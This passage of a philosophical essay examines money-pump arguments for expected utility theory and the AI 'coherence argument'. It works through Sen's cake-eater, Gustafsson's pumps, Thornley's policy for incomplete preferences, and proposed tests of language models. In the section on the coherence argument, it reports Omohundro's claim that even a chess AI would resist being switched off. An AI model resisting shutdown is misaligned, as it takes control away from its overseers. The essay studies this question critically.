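The conservative version is meant for agents with preferential gaps, so it cannot help the cake-eater, who definitely prefers S at the last step. Suppose an agent with such a gap plans to keep an apple, turns down an orange, and is then offered the orange minus a dollar. The conservative agent keeps the apple. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the worse orange then, because the only reason against it was that the better orange was available, and it no longer is.

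David Gauthier has defended the counter-preferential version by arguing that following the plan leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. That is true of the guest, who would otherwise have paid a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is no longer relevant at the last step, because the guest is then choosing between M and S, not between M and M minus a dollar.

He also objects that a guest who can revise their preferences or constrain their later choices at the start has an option that the original sequence did not include. Odysseus, for example, could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and those were different options. We could also make the extra option bad enough that the guest would not take it, which would leave them facing the original offers.

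Rabinowicz rejects a similar objection. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot" and must decide again at each step whether to carry on. Choosing a plan is therefore not a single extra move that the theorist left out of the tree. This seems right about revision, which is how Rabinowicz understands McClennen, but it does not help the constraint version, which denies that the agent can deviate. It also does not answer Gustafsson's main objection to revision, since an agent who escapes the money pump by changing preferences has not shown that the old ones were rational.

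### Lost options and sunk costs

The fine-grained version is the closest to Sen because it includes the history of a choice in the outcome. Sticking to the plan is one of two things Gustafsson considers that an agent might care about. In the Upfront Money Pump, an academic who planned to keep A may prefer "A, as planned" to "C, against the plan". But whatever reasons they had for the plan no longer apply when the dean offers C. Apart from the plan, they prefer C to A, as they already did when they adopted it.

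The other is avoiding being money-pumped. At the last offer of the standard pump, the academic holds B and might refuse to pay for A⁻ because they could once have kept A for free. Gustafsson calls this honouring a sunk cost. A is gone whatever the academic does now, so its loss should not affect the choice between A⁻ and B. Gustafsson can still fault people who are pumped, because he objects to paying for what one can still keep for free.

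A defender might reply that no cost is sunk at the start of the Upfront Money Pump, when the academic could still refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that after refusing they could no longer be pumped, so they would follow their ordinary preferences and trade A for B. Since they can foresee this, they should already regard A as lost. This answer is weaker than his others, because an academic who refuses out of dislike for being pumped ends up with B without paying, and so avoids being pumped. Gustafsson can say only that it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake.

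In a well-known example from the economist Mark Machina, lost options seem to matter. A mother has one treat that cannot be divided, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers giving her the treat, although Benjamin no longer has a chance of winning. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that the mother's preferences violate either the assumption that considerations irrelevant to her values should not determine her choices or the assumption that consequentialist reasoning looks only forward. Gustafsson does not object to the mother's preferences, because he says that Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes.

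The cake-eater should get the same allowance. If a fair coin toss can change what giving Abigail the treat amounts to, then having left L for others can change what eating M amounts to. The sunk-cost objection works against a guest who keeps M only because they planned to, but not against one who keeps M because passing up L was all that good manners required. However, the second guest wants M at the last step and needs no resolve to keep it, so the fine-grained version is the defence by redescription again.

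Verbeek's other paper describes an agent whose own standard makes lost options matter. The agent does not know how likely three events are and wants to minimise regret, which is the gap between what they get and the most they could have got in the same event.

| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with A, B and C available | Greatest regret with only A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
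| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

The agent picks A when A, B and C are all available, but picks C when B is not. Verbeek argues that someone who has just turned B down should still compare A and C with B, because they could have had B and may regret not having it. Resoluteness is the right way to plan by the agent's own standard. Gustafsson could still ask whether it is rational to give regret over B any weight once B is no longer available.

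### Does rationality require resolve?

Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent can avoid exploitation, provided the agent regards at least one outcome as worth choosing when all of them are still available. He denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because what it is rational to do now depends on present beliefs and values, including beliefs about how one will act later. His alternative, "wise choice", is to consider only the plans one expects to carry out. A guest who knows they can stick to a plan keeps M for free, while a guest who knows they lack this ability pays the dollar. On this view both choose rationally, though the ability is worth having.

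He compares the weaker-willed guest to a married couple who share their assets but decide separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. An exploiter can trade with each in turn until the couple have paid to get back what they started with, although neither has cyclic preferences and each trade makes sense to the person who makes it. Gustafsson would point out that in his pumps the same person has the same preferences throughout, so the loss can't be blamed on a second person.

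Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental rationality without separability*, examines a parallel dispute about people who break the sure-thing principle. Some critics of the argument that these people are irrational, such as Teddy Seidenfeld, accept that they suffer losses but deny that this is irrational, because nothing better was available to them. Others, including McClennen, agree that the losses would be irrational but deny that these people have to suffer them. Thoma traces the disagreement to which preferences set the agent's ends. If those are preferences among the options still open, a guest who takes S at the last step serves them well, but if they are preferences among everything open at the start, the guest should keep M.

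Thoma argues that neither standard alone supports both backward induction and the requirement to end up with what one would have picked in a single choice at the start. Gustafsson, answering a later version of the argument, sees no reason not to adopt both, since they never conflict for people who obey expected utility theory. If someone's preferences force them to violate one, he takes that as proof of irrationality. Thoma had already considered combining the standards in the 2018 paper, and concluded that an agent with conflicting ends would have to find a compromise, not change preferences until the conflict disappeared. Gustafsson therefore still needs a reason to hold the guest to both standards, and that reason cannot assume that menu-dependent preferences are irrational.

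The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou would assess the series of choices as a whole. As Thoma describes the proposal, rationality requires agents with disorderly preferences, barring surprises, not to end up in a worse broad category of outcome than they could have reached. Thoma notes that this conflicts with "time-slice rationality", the view of many decision theorists that rationality constrains an agent only at a single time. The guest who pays might still meet Andreou's standard, since having M and having M minus a dollar would presumably fall into the same category.

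## What this means for the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Some writers on artificial intelligence use money pumps to argue that sufficiently advanced AI will come to behave as if it maximises expected utility. They reason that agents that do not maximise expected utility are liable to avoidable losses. This is known as the coherence argument.

### From avoidable losses to a prediction

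The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he points out that we can't simply assume that an AI with a complicated history will obey a list of axioms. He starts instead from vulnerabilities, which are anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it by its own standards. Evolution removes vulnerabilities only in situations that actually arise. He recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. An AI that can redesign itself could look for such weaknesses before anything triggers them. Omohundro adds in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that it would have an incentive to remove each one, provided that doing so didn't take too many resources. He thinks this process leads to an agent that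 maximises expected utility. Even one built to play chess would then resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) includes an example with no exploiter. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. Apart from complications with purchases too big for the remaining budget, Robert can avoid this kind of waste only by spending as if a life had a consistent price. As Sen would expect, Yudkowsky has to stipulate what Robert wants before he can call any of these purchases a mistake.

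The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility.

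Yudkowsky's conclusion is more careful. He grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. But he argues that if an AI is so capable that humans can't spot its mistakes, our best default is to think of it as at least approximately maximising expected utility. This conclusion is compatible with an AI having some small inconsistency that never matters in practice.

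### What the theorems establish

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem supports the first premise, although people in AI safety had been citing several for about fifteen years. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), for example, Omohundro summarises the expected utility theorem as the claim that agents who do not maximise expected utility can lose resources for nothing. But the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about losses. Thornley finds similar gaps elsewhere.

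| Theorem | What it establishes | What the first premise still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | A reason why breaking an axiom leads to a loss |
| Savage | A similar result, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | A reason why breaking an axiom leads to a loss |
| Complete class | A policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no possible circumstance | A reason why preferences must be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |
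| Dutch book | An agent is open to a sure loss from a set of bets exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Some constraint on preferences, since the theorem covers only beliefs |

Yudkowsky calls the complete class theorem the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities, and acknowledges in a footnote that his essay's demonstrations are not proofs. Omohundro did try to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks continuity, and also overlooks completeness by treating preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options.

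Money-pump arguments connect violations of the axioms to losses, but they need assumptions about how the agent chooses. Yudkowsky's pump for independence is an example. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether such a person gets nothing or plays for one of the first two prizes. A switch determines which prize they play for, and it starts on the sure million. They pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin then lets them play, they pay another penny to move it back. Someone who knew about the second offer in advance would see that the first penny bought nothing, and would leave the switch alone. Gustafsson has a pump for independence that he considers compelling, but *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop the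 axiom without becoming exploitable.

Some readers objected to Thornley's title. One of them, commenting on his post, uses "coherence theorem" loosely for any proof that agents who follow certain principles will have a certain property, which includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The commenter compares Thornley to someone who denies that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions do not always hold. Thornley is happy for people to use the term this way, but replies that the first premise remains unsupported. He also denies that he is attacking an extreme position, since he disputes even the weak claim that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

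### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley's counterexample is an agent with a preferential gap. Let A be a Fabergé egg, B a long-lost wedding album, and A⁻ the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

Ruth Chang suggested a pump for such agents. The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers to swap A for B, and then B for A⁻. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. But its preferences do not require it to accept either offer.

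To rule out the loss, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, the agent will not take the egg minus a dollar. He argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backward from them.

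Suppose the agent can take X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If it prefers X to both, it will take X. So if it moves on, at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X, and the policy allows the agent to choose that one. The policy could make the agent act against a preference only by ruling out the better of the two, say Y, and leaving Z. But if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z, so it would not have moved on.

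John Wentworth had earlier suggested that agents with gaps should trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. This rule also stops Chang's pump, but Thornley points out that it fails if the exploiter offers to swap A for B and then B for A⁺ (the egg plus a dollar). The agent refuses the first swap and is left with A when it could have had A⁺.

Thornley's policy, as worded, seems to allow the same mistake. An agent that keeps A at the first offer has not previously turned anything down, so the policy does not stop it. A forward-looking version would stop it by having the agent survey every outcome the offers can lead to, pick one that no other beats, and make the choices that lead to it. If the offers involve no chance events, this never requires the agent to act against a preference, because an outcome that nothing in the whole series beats is still unbeaten when fewer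 options remain.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* presents a stronger pump for incomplete preferences, the Precaution Money Pump. As Thornley explains it, the argument begins with Chang's two swaps. Once the agent holds B, it cannot be irrational to swap B for A⁻, since the agent does not prefer B and can no longer get A. But the two swaps together are irrational, because they leave the agent with A⁻ when it could have had A. Gustafsson assumes that any irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice, so giving up A must have been irrational. An agent must therefore take A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A⁻ and B. Gustafsson uses this requirement to construct a longer series in which the agent has to make choices that lead to a loss.

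The first step depends on Decision-Tree Separability. If the egg the agent gave up still counts against taking A⁻, then taking A⁻ may be the irrational choice, and nothing follows about giving up A. Gustafsson replies that A is no longer available, which is also his reply to conservative resoluteness.

That reply is about rationality. To predict what AI will do, we would instead need to assume that advanced systems will ignore options they can no longer reach. Thornley sees little reason to believe this, since an AI that remembered what it had turned down could avoid losses without giving up any of its preferences. So even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, a capable system might be irrational in this respect and lose nothing by it. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to such a system either.

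Advanced AI may still have complete preferences for some other reason. One commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that does not seem foolish. Another suggested a system for which a complete ranking would take too much computation, and a system that learns human values and so has the same gaps in its preferences. Both seem plausible, but neither shows how training would produce both these gaps and Thornley's policy.

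### Why the cake-eater cannot use the policy for free

Thornley's agents break a different consistency condition from Sen's. An agent with gaps in its preferences that may choose any unbeaten option satisfies contraction consistency, because if nothing on a large menu beats an option, nothing on a smaller menu drawn from it does either. But it breaks expansion consistency, as in the case of the apple and the orange. Sen's cake-eater satisfies expansion consistency but breaks contraction consistency.

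This difference determines what an agent gives up by following the policy. An agent with gaps in its preferences can stick to an unbeaten outcome, because removing other options never makes that outcome worse than one that remains. The cake-eater, by contrast, no longer considers M the best slice once L is gone.

In the second cake sequence, the guest can pay a dollar to keep M before the exploiter withdraws L and offers S. Suppose the guest declines to pay and follows Thornley's policy. While L was available, they ranked S below M minus a dollar, the option they turned down. The policy forbids S under that ranking, so the guest keeps M for free. But with only M and S left, they would rather have S, so keeping M goes against their current preference. If they instead rank the slices as they would when offered two at a time, S is better than everything they turned down. The policy then permits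 S, and a guest who foresees this pays the dollar.

The academic with cyclic preferences has a similar problem. In the Upfront Money Pump, the policy would stop them from taking C once they had turned down B, so they would keep A even though they prefer C to A.

The policy does make the choices of Thornley's agents depend on past options. An agent offered A⁻ or B with no history may take either, but one that gave up A to get B must keep B when offered A⁻. It chooses as if A were still on the menu, much like a guest who counts every slice offered so far. Past options can reverse the guest's preferences, but they only rule out some of the choices that the agent's preferences left open.

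### Final states and whole histories

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result about behaviour that needs no trades or exploiters. In their model, an agent moves through a series of states, each action fully determines the next state, and only the final state has value. They show that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. Suppose an agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is. It passes up y when it starts from x, and x when it starts from y, so its policy can be optimal only if x and y are equally valuable, and the same is true of every other pair.

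The theorem does not cover uncertainty about the current state, which Wentworth and Lorell say would destroy the proof. It also doesn't show that the agent loses anything. An agent with preferential gaps between all the states might stay in its current state every time, and never end up with something it considers worse than what it could have had.

Without prices, the cake-eater's choices pass this test. A ranking that puts M and S level, above L, permits everything the guest does, because a tie allows either choice. With prices, no ranking fits. When all three slices are offered and only M costs a dollar, the guest takes M, so M minus a dollar must be worth at least as much as S. When only M and S are offered and S costs a dollar, the guest takes S, so S minus a dollar must be worth at least as much as M. If a dollar has any value, M is worth more than M minus a dollar, and S more than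 S minus a dollar, so M would have to be worth more than itself.

These results depend on attaching values to final states, which Sen would call culmination outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell accept that if the agent can also value what happens along the way, any policy is optimal for some values. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. This agent maximises utility if it most wants a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

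Knowing only that an AI maximises utility over whole histories therefore tells us almost nothing about what it will do next. We could try to infer its utility function from its past behaviour, but that behaviour fits both a function that ranks continuing to pay pennies highest and one that ranks stopping highest. The same problem affects predictions that an AI will correct itself. Thornley imagines a system that pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The system has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but may have none if it cares about sequences of trades.

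Bales suggests restoring some predictive content by arguing for limits on the utility function. For example, advanced AI might have fairly simple goals, or goals like those that current training methods produce. Wentworth and Lorell say their kind of coherence applies when long-range goals dominate an agent's choices. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asks why we should expect a superintelligence to be such an agent. Sen's cases make this a fair question, because his polite guests and newspaper readers are ordinary people who care about how an outcome comes about. An AI trained to ask permission before acting might also care about something that isn't part of the final state.

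### How strong is the pressure to avoid losses?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the triviality objection proves less than people suppose. Even if an observer can rationalise everything a system does, the system has a reason to change if its internal motivations conflict. In one example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The assistant may have wanted exactly that series of purchases, but if it wanted a good membership and more money, it has wasted money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to fix this. Grace expects such repairs to reduce the conflict between a system's goals while leaving the goals much the same, so the system would pursue them more effectively.

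Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure would also affect different agents differently. If an agent has gaps in its preferences but never wastes anything, others do not have this reason to fill those gaps. A cake-eater who pays for good manners resembles Grace's example of a creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays, which she says faces no obvious internal pressure to change because it is not incoherent. Its owners may still want to change it if they have to pay for its Tuesday purchases.

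Bales doubts the second premise, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Immunity to money pumps is useful only if someone is likely to try one, and it does not protect an agent from fraud or threats. It also takes effort that developers could spend on making a system better at finance, say, and maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable. An AI with cyclic preferences might not choose to build a successor without them, because the successor would pay for some things that the original AI ranks as worse.

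*AI prediction case study 5* also argues that an agent that departs from expected utility theory will not necessarily be driven to change, even if it will lose assets. Some humans, for example, have no wish to become rational in this sense.

Bales also explains why the argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. An agent that violates the axiom may pay a penny to avoid even a tiny risk of some terrible outcome. It loses the penny for certain, but it reduces its risk in return. Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money pump for it works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour. He concludes that exploitation will probably push advanced AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it often meets, though not necessarily very close. The argument doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

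### What tests of AI systems could show

Researchers could look for these patterns in a language model. To distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, they could find two options between which the model's choices vary and add a small bonus to one of them. If the model is indifferent, it should then consistently choose the option with the bonus. To look for menu dependence, they could add a decoy, an option plainly worse than one of the original two, and see whether the model's choices between the original options change. They could test exploitability by describing all the offers to the model in advance and checking whether it ends up with a worse version of what it started with.

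The results would need careful interpretation. A decoy might give the model information about the other options, just as Sen's tea-drinker learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine. Choices that form a cycle across separate conversations might arise because the model doesn't remember its earlier choices, in which case they would be weak evidence of what it would do if it saw the whole series at once.

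Extrapolating to more advanced systems would also be risky. Bales notes that training may bring a system close to maximising expected utility only in situations like those it was trained on. More capable agents also don't always come closer to satisfying the axioms. He cites evidence that many nonhuman animals come closer than humans do, perhaps because agents with more detailed preferences have more ways to be inconsistent. And a model that avoided every money pump might still have incomplete preferences and follow a policy like Thornley's.
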